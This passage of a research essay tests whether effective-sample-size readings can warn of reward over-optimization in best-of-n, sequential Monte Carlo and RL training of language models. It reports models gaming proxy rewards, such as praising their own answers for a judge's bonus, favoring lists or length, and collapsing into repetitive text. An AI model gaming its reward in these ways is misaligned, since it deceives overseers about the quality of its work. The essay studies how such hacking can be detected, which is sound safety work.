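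An alarm set at an ESS fraction of 0.1 would first go off at n = 32 for all six combinations, if n is restricted to powers of two. The three Skywork alarms would be false. The alarm for Qwen with OASST would be five doublings late. The alarms for Gemma and Llama with OASST could be early or late, depending on where the peak lies between n = 2 and n = 128. At best, the alarm would give two timely warnings, one late one and three false ones.

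Other thresholds do no better at separating the two reward models. Any threshold between 0.0078 and 0.75 produces the same three false alarms by n = 256. With a threshold below 0.0078, the alarm never goes off, so it misses every fall. A rule based only on n performs identically.

The false alarms can also reduce the gain. One of the more cautious methods for choosing n gained an average of 16.2 points for Gemma with Skywork, 7.5 points less than always using 256 candidates.

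The smaller losses in the table are uncertain. The large pools remove most of the noise from sampling answers, but the choice of test questions still adds some. If the change in accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error over 1,319 questions is 0.7 points, so Llama's loss of 0.5 points could easily disappear on a new set of questions. The differences between the two reward models are much too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

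### An artificial test in which ESS could help

Schweisthal and colleagues also built an artificial problem with 24 possible outputs. Sixteen are ordinary, each with a probability of 6 percent and a true reward between 0.55 and 0.85. The other eight are bad, each with a probability of 0.5 percent and a true reward between 0.05 and 0.25. The proxy reward equals the true reward, plus 0.65 for bad outputs, so two of the bad outputs rank highest.

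With so few outputs, repeats are common, and the ESS fraction is no longer a function of n alone. The alarm therefore has a chance to beat its rival. From the published probabilities, we can calculate the exact weights for the faulty score and for an accurate one:

| n | ESS fraction, accurate score | ESS fraction, faulty score | True reward, accurate score | True reward, faulty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
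| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.079 | 0.070 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.062 | 0.036 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 0.060 | 0.0089 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

The ESS fraction eventually separates the two scores, but too late to serve as a warning. With the accurate score it levels off near 0.06, because the best output has a probability of 6 percent. With the faulty score it keeps falling toward 0.005, the probability of the top bad output. Schweisthal and colleagues give 8 as the best n for the faulty score, and at that point the two fractions are equal to three decimal places. At n = 32 they are still close, although true reward is already slightly below that of a single draw. The gap becomes large only at n = 64, three doublings after the peak.

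In practice, we would have no accurate score to compare with, only the formula for best-of-n without ties, which gives 0.062, 0.031 and 0.0078 for the last three rows. The faulty score's values are all slightly higher, so its weights look *less* concentrated than expected. If the bad outputs were common and the best output rare, the accurate score would instead have the lower ESS fraction.

### The peaks as ESS fractions

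The next table converts each available peak using (2n−1)/n². Where a study reports only a fall between two values of n, the table uses the smaller n.

| Setting | n at which true reward starts to fall | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with OASST (Schweisthal and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |
| Soda handover, noisy positions (Khattar and colleagues) | 5 | 0.36 |
| Artificial problem with 24 outputs (Schweisthal and colleagues) | 8 | 0.23 |
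| Safety around people, over-responsive simulator (Khattar and colleagues) | 30 | 0.066 |
| Verifier for GSM8K (Cobbe and colleagues) | about 400 | 0.005 |
| Gemma and Llama with OASST (Schweisthal and colleagues) | between 2 and 128 | 0.75 to 0.016 |
| Llama with OASST on GSM8K (Yu and colleagues) | below 512 | above 0.0039 |
| Three language models with Skywork (Schweisthal and colleagues) | no fall found up to 256 | below 0.0078, if at all |
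| Cautious ensembles (Coste and colleagues) | no fall up to 12,500 | below 0.00016, if at all |

Even without the first row, the known values differ by a factor of about 70. An alarm set at 0.4 would go off in time for most of these falls, but it goes off at n = 5, and stopping there would rule out nearly all further selection, even with reward models that stay reliable up to 12,500 candidates. An alarm set at 0.005 would allow more selection with those models, but it would go off more than three doublings of n too late for four of the five falls with a known starting point.

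Some spread between the rows is natural because their tasks and measures differ. Comparisons within a study are stronger evidence because the task and the language model stay the same. These comparisons lead to the same conclusion, both for the five seeds of Coste and colleagues and for the two reward models of Schweisthal and colleagues.

A simple calculation explains why the peaks are so scattered. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's answers are exploits that score higher than everything else. They make up half of what best-of-n returns when n is about 0.69/p, and the ESS fraction is then about 2.9p. That is 0.14 if 5 percent of the answers are exploits, and 0.003 if one in 1,000 is. Choosing a threshold on the ESS fraction therefore means guessing how common the exploits are. Khalaf and colleagues varied this share by reversing the relation between proxy and true reward above different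 cutoffs in the proxy ranking. Even when only the top 5 percent of answers were affected, plain best-of-n did worse than well-tuned softer selection once n reached about 50.

### Rejection sampling with exponential weights

Exponential weights depend on the scores, so two reward models can have different ESS fractions at the same setting, and the test could in principle succeed. Let Z(β) be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the reference policy, where r is the proxy reward and β the selection strength, and let m(β) be the mean proxy reward after selection. Then

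$$\text{ESS fraction} = \frac{Z(\beta)^2}{Z(2\beta)}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\beta}\log(\text{ESS fraction}) = -2\,\big[m(2\beta) - m(\beta)\big]$$

The ESS fraction at strength β depends on what selection would do at strength 2β, because squaring an exponential weight doubles β. A group's share of the total squared weight at β is therefore its share of the output at 2β. In the earlier example, where one output in 1,000 had a proxy reward of 6, this rare group makes up only 1.7 percent of the selected outputs at β = 0.5. But it already has 20 percent of the squared weight, which is its share of the output at β = 1.

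Squared exponential weights correspond to stronger optimization, so the ESS fraction can give early warning of its effects. In best-of-n, the squared weights also correspond to stronger selection, from 2n − 1 candidates. But without ties, their total is the same for every reward model at a given n, so the ESS fraction can't indicate which answers that stronger selection will favor.

ESS provides early detection of a group of outputs that the proxy reward strongly favors, but it does not measure whether those outputs are good. For exponential weights, the slope of the mean true reward with respect to β is the covariance between true reward and proxy reward among the selected outputs, so the mean true reward peaks when this covariance falls to zero. Khalaf and colleagues use a version of this condition to tune soft best-of-n, but this tuning requires samples of the true reward.

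None of the studies above measured ESS with exponential weights, but Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection with the robot. They kept n at 75 and divided the simulator's scores by their typical spread before applying β. The best of the four values of β they tried was 16 with the under-responsive simulator, 8 with the over-responsive one and 2 with noisy positions. Compared with always taking the top score, these values raised safe completion by 4.3, 4.4 and 1.3 points, respectively. With 600 episodes per setting, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.9 points, so the advantage of soft selection is uncertain.

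If the scores at each decision are roughly normal, β values of 8 and 16 give an ESS fraction close to 0.026, the value for hard best-of-75. An alarm set at 0.1 would then have stopped selection before it reached the best setting in two of the three cases.

A proper test on rejection sampling would follow the same steps as for best-of-n, with β in place of n. The tester should first standardize the scores for each prompt. The rival alarm should use β, the spread of the scores and the number of candidates. The ESS alarm should respond only to concentration beyond the level expected from these three values.

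Most of the data for this test already exist. Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts with reward models trained on four amounts of data, at two noise levels and with four random seeds. Every answer also has a gold score. Applying exponential weights to these answers would show, without generating new text, whether ESS falls earlier for the reward models that over-optimize than for those that don't.

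## Testing the alarm on sequential Monte Carlo and training runs

The strongest published evidence for a concentration alarm comes from SMC on competition mathematics. Giannone and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the ESS fraction and the chance of a correct answer on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from a US contest for strong high-school students. They also found that flattening the weights whenever ESS is low usually improves accuracy. Weight concentration can therefore signal trouble in SMC, but the cause may be poor search rather than an exploited reward model.

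### The correlation between ESS and success

The experiments tested four Qwen language models, ranging from 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, using 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 particles. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored the partial solutions at every step and also selected the final answer.

Giannone and colleagues attribute the correlation to overconfident scores. On 128 problems from MATH-500, they compared the scores of 1,000-token partial solutions with each one's estimated chance of ending in a correct answer, and the scores were usually too high. They argue that a few partial solutions therefore get most of the weight early on, so the sampler drops others that might have succeeded.

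However, inflated scores do not concentrate the weights by themselves. In the published algorithm, a particle's weight is proportional to its score s, which lies between 0 and 1. The square of such a number is never larger than the number itself, so

$$\text{ESS fraction} = \frac{(\text{mean of } s)^2}{\text{mean of } s^2} \;\ge\; \text{mean of } s$$

If the scores average 0.9, the ESS fraction is at least 0.9, even if every partial solution is wrong. The weights concentrate only when most scores are far below the highest one.

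The same bound suggests a simpler explanation for the correlation. On an easy problem, most partial solutions are good and get high scores, which guarantees a high ESS fraction, and the final answer is likely to be right. Giannone and colleagues pooled their data over trajectories and particle budgets, so differences in difficulty could produce the correlation even if concentration did no harm. For example, suppose easy problems have an ESS fraction of 0.8 and a success rate of 60 percent, hard problems have 0.3 and 5 percent, and ESS is unrelated to success among runs on the same problem. The pooled data would show a strong correlation, but an alarm set at 0.5 would only distinguish hard problems from easy ones.

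Pooling over budgets causes a different distortion. The ESS fraction can't fall below 0.5 with two particles, but it can fall to 0.03 with 32. Small budgets therefore tend to have higher fractions, and they usually solve fewer problems, which would weaken the correlation. Using raw ESS would instead strengthen it, because larger budgets allow both a higher ESS and more correct answers.

A cleaner test would be to run each problem many times with the same number of particles and check whether a low ESS in the first few steps predicts which of those runs fail. This would remove the effects of problem difficulty and particle budget, and show whether the concentration comes early enough to be a warning.

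### Flattening the weights when ESS is low

An experiment that changes the weights is better evidence of cause and effect. Giannone and colleagues did this with a method called *entropic particle filtering*. If the ESS fraction is at or below 0.5 during the first half of a run, the sampler raises every score to the power 1/τ before resampling, where

$$\tau = \max\!\left(1,\; \frac{1 - t/T}{\text{ESS fraction}}\right)$$

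Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. Suppose that a tenth of the way through a run, one of eight particles has a score of 0.9 and the others have 0.05 each. The ESS is 1.9, so τ is 3.8. With this τ, the leading particle's weight falls from 18 times to 2.1 times that of each of the others, and the ESS rises to 7.2.

(A formula in their appendix can mislead anyone who wants to compute these values. It gives ESS as N/(1 + variance of the weights), which is right only if the weights average 1. Their own example has normalized weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The ESS is 1.1, but putting the variance of these weights into the formula gives 3.3.)

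Giannone and colleagues tested the method with all four language models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, with five runs per setting. Averaged over the five particle budgets, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 5.3 percentage points in six of the eight combinations of model and exam, and fell by 0.6 and 0.8 points in the other two. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so most of these gains amount to less than one extra problem per exam.

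The two largest gains are doubtful. The tables list the same five accuracies for the new method with Qwen2.5-7B on the 2025 exam and with Qwen3-1.7B on the 2024 exam. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence, so the next table shows the average gain over the standard sampler both with and without these two combinations.

| Particles | Average gain, all eight combinations (points) | Average gain without the two identical rows (points) |
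|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| 8 | +3.6 | +2.5 |
| 16 | +3.8 | +4.0 |
| 32 | +5.4 | +2.8 |

The row for two particles is a useful check on the noise. With two particles, the ESS fraction reaches 0.5 only if one of them has all the weight, so the method almost never changes anything. The losses of 1 and 2 points in that row are therefore probably chance, and gains of 3 or 4 points with more particles are not much larger. Still, the gains appear where the method can act. (Giannone and colleagues write that the advantage shrinks as the number of particles grows, but their tables show the opposite.)

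The two samplers also differ in how they resample. As printed, the standard algorithm redraws its particles independently, while the new one uses systematic resampling, which loses fewer particles by chance. Part of the gain may come from the resampling method rather than the flatter weights. Running the standard algorithm with systematic resampling at each budget would separate the two effects.

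The benefit also depended on how long the answers could be. With Qwen3-1.7B on the 2025 exam and a limit of 12,000 tokens, the new method reached 38.9 percent accuracy and the standard one 26.6 percent. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the new method did slightly worse than the standard one, at 18.9 percent compared with 20.0. The standard method tended to converge on short answers, while the new one also produced much longer ones.

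### Lost diversity without proxy exploitation

These results support the view that losing too many partial solutions early lowers accuracy. But this loss can happen even when the reward model has no systematic bias. Suppose a sampler has 16 partial solutions, each with an independent 25 percent chance of being on the right track. If the early scores are pure noise but differ widely, the sampler may copy one partial solution 16 times, which leaves a 25 percent chance of success. If it keeps all 16 until the reward model can recognize a correct answer, the chance is 99 percent.

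In this example, early concentration loses the benefit of many particles, but the result is no worse than a single draw from the reference policy. Over-optimization can do more damage, as in the invented case with trick answers, where best-of-256 reduced accuracy from 70 to 8 percent.

The AIME results look more like a wasted search than over-optimization. Going from 2 to 32 particles raised the standard sampler's accuracy in six of the eight combinations and left it unchanged in the other two. The process reward model's scores also fit this explanation. When the new method flattened the weights, its average score per step fell below the standard sampler's for the first 50 to 60 steps, but it later found higher-scoring solutions. If the standard sampler had been exploiting the reward model, weaker selection should have lowered the final score while raising accuracy, but both improved.

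Giannone and colleagues also tried a weaker reward model that was even more overconfident, and their method still outperformed the standard sampler on the 2024 exam. But they acknowledge that the method cannot correct a consistently inaccurate signal. If the reward model always scores a certain kind of wrong answer highest, keeping more particles only delays the selection of such an answer, particularly because the same model chooses the final answer.

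Used as an alarm, their threshold would also go off too often to justify stopping a run. One variant of the method generates an extra step for each particle whenever ESS is low in the first half of a run. On AIME 2025, this happened in about 10 to 12 percent of all steps, so a run of 100 steps would set off the alarm about ten times. That rate is acceptable if each alarm only triggers a small automatic correction.

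### Diffusion models that score their own text

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses the language model's own confidence as the proxy reward, so there is no separate reward model to exploit, although a model can be confidently wrong. The next table compares the final ESS of four particles with the change in accuracy relative to ordinary decoding for LLaDA-1.5. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems.

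| Task | Final ESS | Gain with up to 256 tokens (points) | Gain with up to 512 tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.79 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| MATH | 3.52 | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| HumanEval | 2.65 | +2.8 | +6.1 |
| MBPP | 3.05 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

Accuracy improved in every case, and the largest gain was on the task with the lowest ESS. But four tasks that differ in many ways cannot establish a correlation in either direction. The final ESS also depends on when the sampler last resampled, and the sampler checks the weights only once per 32-token block.

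The same study also found that in 28 percent of blocks, the particle with the highest probability at the end had not been the leader at the start, so a sampler that kept only the early leader would often have discarded the eventual leader. On GSM8K and HumanEval, the final particle with the highest confidence was also the most accurate on average. The confidence score was therefore a useful proxy for accuracy here, and an ESS of 2.65 out of 4 was no reason to stop.

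### Image generation with held-out rewards

The clearest evidence of over-optimization in SMC comes from image generation. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, selected images for a high aesthetic score and then rated them with ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences not used in the selection. The ImageReward score stands in for the true reward.

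Their sampler starts with noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, it predicts the finished image, computes the reward of that prediction, and moves the particle in a direction that increases the reward. The predictions are poor at first because there is still so much noise. *Tempering* reduces the influence of the reward at the start and increases it gradually. At step t, the target distribution is proportional to

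$$p_t(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_t}{\alpha}\,\hat r(x)\right)$$

where p_t is the pretrained model's distribution at that step, r̂ is the predicted reward, and α sets the final strength of selection. The factor λ_t rises from 0 to 1. Without tempering, it is 1 from the beginning.

Without tempering, the sampler over-optimized the aesthetic score, and ImageReward was low even with 32 particles. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles were enough for high values of both metrics. Two fixed schedules, which reached full strength after 30 and 90 steps, and one that adapted during the run gave similar results. Tempering also kept the intermediate images closer to those the pretrained model normally produces.

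In another experiment, Kim and colleagues gave each method only 1,024 aesthetic ratings from which to learn an approximate reward. A method that retrained the image model reached an aesthetic score of 6.88 but an ImageReward of −0.31, while a version of their SMC sampler reached an aesthetic score of 6.77 and an ImageReward of 1.25. The retraining method would have looked better to anyone who checked only the aesthetic score.

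Kim and colleagues argue that tempering makes the weights more even, and they prove that it lowers an upper bound on the sampling variance. If it also raised ESS in the tempering experiment, then the runs with higher ESS did better on the held-out reward, which would support the alarm. The comparison plots rewards and distance from normal images but not ESS, so this has yet to be tested.

Even if it is correct, ESS would not be measuring how extreme the target is, because λ_t ends at 1 in both versions and so their final target is the same. With unlimited particles, both would produce the same distribution of images, with identical importance weights relative to the pretrained model. The difference in ImageReward therefore comes from how well a small number of particles approximates the target.

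ESS can also fail to reveal over-optimization when the sampler moves particles toward higher rewards. The weights correct for the difference between the distribution the sampler draws from and its target distribution. If the reward-guided moves matched the target perfectly, all weights would be equal and ESS would be at its maximum, even if every image exploited the reward. A high ESS therefore shows that the guidance is accurate, not that the images are still close to the pretrained model's.

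### ESS in reinforcement learning logs

Training logs have a similar problem. Reinforcement learning samples a batch of texts from a language model, scores them with a reward, and updates the model's parameters to make higher-scoring texts more likely. To save time, training often continues on texts from a slightly older version of the model. The logged weights then compare the current policy with this older one instead of the original reference policy, so their ESS measures how outdated the data are.

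Training can fail completely even when this kind of ESS is high. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair scientific simulation programs. A checker determined the reward by running each repaired program and comparing its results with reference values. In one run, the reward rose at first and then fell below its starting level, while the number of tokens per turn fell by more than two-thirds.

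Geng and colleagues traced the collapse to unfinished attempts. An attempt that ran out of turns or tokens could get a reward of zero, so training discouraged long attempts even when they were making progress. The model learned to write shorter turns, and then ran out of turns more often. When the researchers excluded the text of unfinished attempts from the updates, the reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.36 to 0.86 for one simulation program and from 0.29 to 0.57 for another.

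In this setup, the data were only one update old. The training objective also gave no further credit for raising a token's probability above 1.3 times its earlier value, or for lowering it below 0.8 times. If all the ratios stay within these limits, the lowest possible ESS fraction is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.8 \times 1.3}{(0.8 + 1.3)^2} = 0.94$$

This holds whether the reward is rising or collapsing. The limits remove an incentive for larger changes but don't strictly prevent them, so some ratios may fall outside the limits. Geng and colleagues also cap the weights at 2 when they correct for outdated data. A cap can hide concentration, so a monitor should use the uncapped weights. For example, if 99 weights are 0.5 and one is 50.5, the ESS is about 4, but capping the largest weight at 2 raises it to about 92.

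The unit matters here too, because a log entry that gives only "ESS" could refer to single tokens or whole texts. If the KL divergence between two policies is 0.0006 per token and the log ratios are roughly normal, the ESS fraction is 0.999 for single tokens and, provided the tokens contribute independently, about 0.30 for whole texts of 1,000 tokens.

ESS can also fall when nothing is wrong with the reward. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of language models that solve problems by writing messages to one another. The usual training procedure generates a set of conversations, then updates the models one after another on that set. But once the first model changes, the others would see different messages, so the old conversations no longer represent what the team does.

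Xie and colleagues measured this mismatch as the difference between the training objective on old and on fresh conversations. It grew almost with the square of the number of models when conversations were reused, and roughly in proportion to that number with fresh conversations before each update. They did not express the mismatch as ESS, but importance weights on the reused conversations would become more uneven for the same reason. They limit each update to a KL divergence of 0.01 per message. If a conversation contains ten messages from models that have since been updated, the total is about 0.1, which corresponds to an ESS fraction of 0.82 if the log ratios are normally distributed.

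This kind of drift reduced accuracy. A team of three 8-billion-parameter models solved 71.1 percent of the AIME 2024 problems after training on reused conversations and 88.1 percent after training on fresh ones. A low ESS would have been a useful warning that the data were out of date. Generating new conversations restores the ESS to its maximum but does not return the models to their original behavior.

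Neither experiment demonstrates over-optimization. In the run by Geng and colleagues, the reward used for training fell too, and it came from running the programs rather than from a learned proxy. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to outdated data, not to errors in the reward.

### Comparing with the original policy

Measuring how far training has moved the model requires weights that compare the current policy with the one from before training. A simple calculation shows how much the two ESS fractions can differ. Suppose 1 percent of the original policy's outputs contain an exploit, and each update multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.2 without changing the relative probabilities among outputs that contain it or among those that don't.

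| Updates | Share of outputs with the exploit | ESS fraction, compared with the previous update | ESS fraction, compared with the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 1 |
| 13 | 10% | 0.997 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 49% | 0.992 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.9996 | 0.010 |

The ESS fraction measured against the previous update never falls below 0.99, and it is almost 1 again when nearly every output contains the exploit. Measured against the original policy, it has dropped to 0.56 by the time one output in ten contains the exploit. Both columns would have the same values as they do here if the rare outputs were correct solutions to a hard problem instead, so the comparison with the original policy measures the total change but does not show whether it is harmful.

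There are two ways to estimate the coverage coefficient for this comparison. One is to draw texts from the original policy and average the squared weights, but a small batch can easily miss the exploit. The other is to draw texts from the current policy and average the weights themselves, which works because

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{current}}[w], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y)}$$

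After 50 updates, 99 percent of the current policy's texts contain the exploit and have a weight of about 99, so even a small batch gives a good estimate of the average weight. The ESS fraction is one divided by that average. These texts are already in the training log, and calculating their probabilities under the original policy takes only one extra pass through that model.

Both models provide normalized probabilities, so the weights contain no unknown constant and should average about 1 over texts from the original policy. An average well below 1 would mean that the sample is missing important outputs. For very long texts, the weights vary so much that their averages are unreliable. The mean of log w over the current policy's texts, which estimates the KL divergence, is much more stable, but it emphasizes the few texts with the largest weights less.

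## Sorting harmful from benign concentration

An ESS fraction of 0.001 may be what a perfect reward signal should produce. Suppose one in 1,000 reference answers is correct and a checker accepts only the correct ones. Each correct answer then has a weight of 1,000 and the ESS fraction is 0.001, even though the checker makes no errors that selection could exploit.

When a reading exceeds the sampler's baseline and neither a changed reward scale nor longer sequences explain it, the extra concentration comes from the task, errors in the proxy, or both. Distinguishing these causes requires looking at the outputs. Best-of-n without ties never exceeds its baseline, and some kinds of exploitation leave the weights nearly even, so the outputs are worth checking at regular intervals even if the alarm never goes off.

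### Rare correct answers and strict formats

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used a small language model, Gemma-2B, to generate 10,000 solutions to each problem in a set of competitive programming problems, then ran the problems' test cases on them. Only 0.02 percent of the solutions passed, but 7.1 percent of the problems had at least one that did. The average success rate on those problems was therefore about 0.3 percent. Selecting solutions by their test results would give an average ESS fraction of about 0.003 on them, which would be harmless as long as the tests are sound.

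When correct answers are this rare, a small batch may contain no accepted output. If one answer in 1,000 is correct, this happens in 90 percent of batches of 100, and the ESS formula then divides zero by zero. A monitor should record such batches as a separate outcome.

A checker can also add concentration by rejecting correct answers. When Brown and colleagues ran the test suites on solutions that the data set lists as correct, some failed in 35 of 122 problems, partly because the tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. If a checker rejects all of the wrong answers and a random half of the correct ones, the ESS fraction falls by half, but every accepted answer is still correct.

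Strict formats have the same effect as rare correct answers. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain rejection sampling accepts less than 1 percent of outputs in many structured domains. The ESS fraction is then below 0.01 only because most outputs break the format's rules, such as the syntax of a programming language. The paper's method records which beginnings cannot lead to a valid output and excludes them from later draws. When it generated test files for a database program, its rejection rate fell to between 70 and 95 percent after 100 samples, while a simpler method in some cases still rejected more than 99 percent after 1,000.

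The better sampler raises the ESS fraction among its proposals to between 0.05 and 0.30, but the accepted outputs follow exactly the same distribution as before. A monitor that computes weights relative to the current proposals would show a large improvement even though selection has not changed. Computing weights relative to the reference policy avoids this error.

Whether a constraint is harmless depends on what the true reward includes. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues (2026) made small language models use particular constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing", in conversations with learners of English. A model with half a billion parameters used the target construction in 58 percent of its replies with one particle and 98 percent with eight. Human raters who judged a sample of the replies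 broadly agreed with the automatic evaluation.

In another experiment, McCurdy and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model for up to six constructions at once. Going from 1 to 32 particles raised the average share of targets met from 49 to 78 percent, but average ratings fell from 4.12 to 3.94 for appropriateness and from 4.20 to 4.02 for relevance. With the same weights, selection helped a great deal if the true reward is practice with the grammar, but may have done slight harm if it is a natural reply.

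High weights can even be a sign of quality. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* sums the weights of all particles that give the same result and correlates the total with the result's task score. The correlation was 0.83 for designing drug-like molecules, 0.81 for database queries, 0.79 for stating a planning problem's goal and 0.37 for data science programs. In three of the four tasks, the figure pools many problems, so differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of the correlation, as in the AIME experiments of Giannone and colleagues. For database queries, the correlation was also 0.81 without the extra check on column names and without resampling, which fits this explanation.

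### Hard prompts and imperfect checkers

Correct answers to hard prompts are rare, so hard prompts tend to have low ESS fractions even with a perfect checker. But they are also the prompts on which an imperfect checker does worst. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a formula for this, which holds when the sampler returns one of the accepted candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) writes p for the share of correct answers, τ for the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and f for the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers is s = τp + f(1 − p), and with N candidates the chance of returning a correct answer is

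$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left[1 - (1-s)^N\right]$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts anything. The fraction in front of it is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and no number of candidates can raise success above it. For a checker that accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones, the formula gives the following values:

| Share of reference answers that are correct | ESS fraction, perfect checker | ESS fraction, imperfect checker | Accepted answers that are correct, imperfect checker |
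|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 92% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.011 | 9% |

In the last row, the imperfect checker accepts ten wrong answers for every correct one, but its ESS fraction is 11 times the perfect checker's. An alarm set off by low ESS fractions would therefore be more likely to flag the perfect checker than the imperfect one.

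A small trial would not reveal the problem either. With 10 candidates and one correct answer in 1,000, the chance of success is 0.95 percent with the imperfect checker and 1.0 percent with the perfect one. With 1,000 candidates, the chances are 9 percent and 63 percent. Success never falls as the number of candidates grows, so this is proxy exploitation without over-optimization.

Reward models with graded scores have similar trouble on hard problems. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 competition mathematics problems from an 8-billion-parameter model. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 percent with 100 answers per problem to 98.4 percent with 10,000. Among best-of-n with a reward model, majority voting and a combination of the two, the largest improvement over this range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. For best-of-n without ties, the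 ESS fraction falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 over the same range, so a hundredfold increase in concentration brought almost no benefit.

### Exploits that many outputs share

A flaw that is common under the reference policy can't produce large weights. Suppose half of the reference answers are needlessly long and the reward model gives long answers a bonus, with no other differences in score. If the exponential weights of long answers are e² (about 7.4) times those of short ones, 88 percent of the selected answers are long, and the ESS fraction is 0.63. Even if all the selected answers were long, the ESS fraction would be 0.5, so an alarm set at 0.1 could never detect this flaw.

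Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found preferences of this kind in groups of five reward models trained on human comparisons. Reinforcement learning against the combined scores of one group made summaries about twice as long. Training an assistant model against another group raised the share of its answers with lists to roughly 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. If the original model also used lists 8 percent of the time and training changed nothing else, the ESS fraction would be 0.29. Best-of-6 gives 0.31 with any reward model that produces no ties.

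Once an exploit has spread to nearly all candidates, the weights become even again. An exploit can spread this way when developers train a model on selected outputs and then use that model as the new source of candidates. The next table assumes that an output with the exploit gets 20 times the weight of one without it, with weights calculated relative to the current source.

| Candidates with the exploit | ESS fraction | Selected outputs with the exploit |
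|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.90 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.28 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 95% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 99% |

An ESS fraction of about 0.9 can therefore mean that almost none of the candidates contain the exploit or that almost all of them do. The alarm is most sensitive when around 5 percent of candidates contain it.

Training can pass through this range quickly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a known shortcut, such as praising its own answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. In five of these six, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps.

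Wang and colleagues did not measure ESS, but a bonus that every output earns cancels out of exponential weights, so the weights within a batch would look the same without it. The self-praise bonus still harmed the model, which scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus and 31.7 before any training.

### Reading the heaviest samples

Reading a few outputs is the easiest check and often the most informative. A reader can compare 20 outputs drawn in proportion to their weights with 20 drawn from the reference policy for the same prompts, shuffled to hide which is which. If 10 percent of outputs under the weighted distribution contain an exploit, the 20 weighted draws have an 88 percent chance of including at least one. At 5 percent, the chance is 64 percent. Draws from a small batch may repeat the same output, so taking one from each of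 20 prompts is better.

Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the recorded answers to grade-school problems, to see whether the reasoning was sound or the model had guessed. More than 90 percent were sound. On problems that the model answered correctly at most 10 percent of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, so most of these rare answers deserved to be selected. One was unsound, and the other three belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. Reading the solutions also exposed this error in the checker.

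Recognizing a shortcut does not show that it is harmful. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the judge favored certain words, and early in training the odds of these words appearing were 1.09 times as high in successful outputs as in unsuccessful ones. For self-praise on the same task, the ratio was 0.53. The model began to exploit the favored words at step 116 and self-praise only at step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a shortcut along with good answers if the two tend to occur together. Someone reading the outputs may therefore see the shortcut mostly in good ones at first and dismiss it.

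### True reward by proxy score

The next check is to rank reference outputs by proxy reward, divide them into ten equal groups and plot the average true reward of each group. If true reward falls toward the highest-ranked groups, stronger selection on the proxy will eventually lower it.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes such a plot for a training method in which a small student model writes responses and a teacher model scores them. The score, called the teacher's advantage, is high when the teacher assigns the response's tokens a higher probability than the student does. Cui and colleagues sampled responses to math problems from the untrained student, ranked them by average advantage, and computed the accuracy, length and repetitiveness of each tenth.

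With one pair of models, accuracy rose toward the top of the ranking and responses became shorter. With the other pair, accuracy was close to zero throughout, and responses near the top were much longer and more repetitive. Some of the favored responses repeated a single string until they reached the length limit. The teacher rarely wrote such text, so the problem was not visible in the quality of its own answers.

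The plots matched what happened in training. In the healthy run, accuracy on three years of AIME contests rose from 20.9 to 37.1 percent. In the other run, the share of responses hitting the length limit rose from 4.1 to 99.4 percent, and 38 percent of responses were severely repetitive. The training loss did not indicate the problem, since it converged as smoothly as in the healthy run.

Accuracy in the collapsed run still rose from 0.2 to 5.4 percent, so by accuracy alone, this was proxy exploitation without over-optimization. But the exploitation held accuracy back. When Cui and colleagues left responses that hit the length limit out of the updates, average accuracy over four contests was 13.2 percent instead of 10.2.

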